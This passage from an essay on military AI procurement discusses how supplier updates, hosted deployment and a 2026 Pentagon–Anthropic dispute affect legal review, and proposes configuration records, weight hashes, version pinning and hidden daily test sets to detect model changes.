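Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe two ways a state can become dependent on its supplier. "Version drift" occurs when the supplier updates the model or its safety filters, which may change the model's recommendations and errors even if the update is an improvement. "Audit asymmetry" means the state knows the system only through the supplier's documents and cannot reconstruct why the system gave or withheld an answer.

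Both problems are worst when the model runs on the supplier's servers. Besides replacing the model without notice, the supplier could move it to other chips or run it at lower precision to save money. The army could then not rely on the count of 60 configurations, because it would not know which of them it was using.

A model on the state's own servers is easier to control. Control over such models became an issue in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of its Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them and that Anthropic could not see or control them afterwards. S&P Global reported from an earlier hearing in a parallel case that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon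 systems without consent, although an audit was under way.

If that is right, a state can keep an approved version unchanged only for a while. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The court ruled for the government by two to one on 25 September. Katsas wrote in the opinion that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The case concerned procurement law, not Article 36, but the remark also applies to legal review. Approving one version does not settle whether its successor is lawful, and the supplier largely decides what that successor is like.

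The dispute also shows that a state may have to replace a model quickly for reasons unrelated to its performance. In March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. If the hypothetical army lost its base model in this way, it would need a new reference review and tests of 60 new configurations within six months. Buying from several suppliers would make it less vulnerable but add to the routine work. With three suppliers, it would have to test 2,160 versions a year.

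### Records and contract terms

To know what it is running, an army needs a record for each configuration. A product name or a label such as "4-bit" is not enough. The record should identify:

- the exact file of weights and the method that engineers used to quantize it
- the type of chip, the camera or other sensor, and the version of the serving software
- the settings, including the score at which the program lists a vehicle and any standing instructions to a language model
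- the connected data sources
- the test results, the reference they were compared with, and the legal approval that applies

Engineers can identify the file of weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file. The code changes if even one bit of the file changes. When the program starts, a brigade's laptop could calculate the code and compare it with a list of approved codes, which takes seconds and doesn't require a lawyer. This would detect the engineer's unreported 4-bit copy but not a new camera, so the program has to check the other entries too.

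Each item on a target list should carry the number of its configuration record. Wei and Shu would also log the user's prompts, any rules the output triggered, what people did in response and the result. After a mistaken strike on a lorry, investigators could then rerun the same footage on the same configuration and find out whether other headquarters received the same wrong entry.

For a hosted model, the army has no file to check, so it depends on its contract with the supplier. Wei and Shu recommend "pinning", which keeps the customer on one version until it agrees to move, and the right to roll back to an earlier one. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a military system. To support legal review, the contract should also require the supplier to give notice of changes of chip or precision, as well as of new versions. The supplier should attach an exact version identifier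 to every answer and deliver its test data with each new version. It should also keep the old version available long enough for the army to run both on the same cases, and allow government inspectors to check what is on its servers.

The army would still have to trust the supplier to report the identifier accurately, so it would also need the daily check with a fixed set of test cases, mixed in with ordinary work so that the supplier cannot easily recognise them. In the tests by Kübler and colleagues, restarts and changes of software or hardware flipped 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of answers, which would be four to eight in a set of 300. Rounding to 4 bits flipped 10.6 and 12.6 per cent in two models that otherwise ran normally, or about 32 and 38 of the 300. Blagojevich and Sunderland found smaller changes of both kinds on fixed-choice questions, so the army would first have to measure the normal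 variation in its own model. Three hundred cases are far too few to show whether errors have risen by one percentage point, but they would often be enough to show that somebody has changed the model, and the full comparison could start that day. A subtle update that altered only two or three answers would go unnoticed.

The army must also decide what happens when a check fails. If the program stops, no unreviewed version can influence an attack, but the headquarters loses its list in the middle of a battle and its officers will look for a way around the check. Wei and Shu similarly argue that a system that shuts down whenever a model lacks certification may be safer but is brittle unless something can take its place. The practical answer is to keep the last approved version installed on every machine, including the laptop, so that the program can switch back to it at once.
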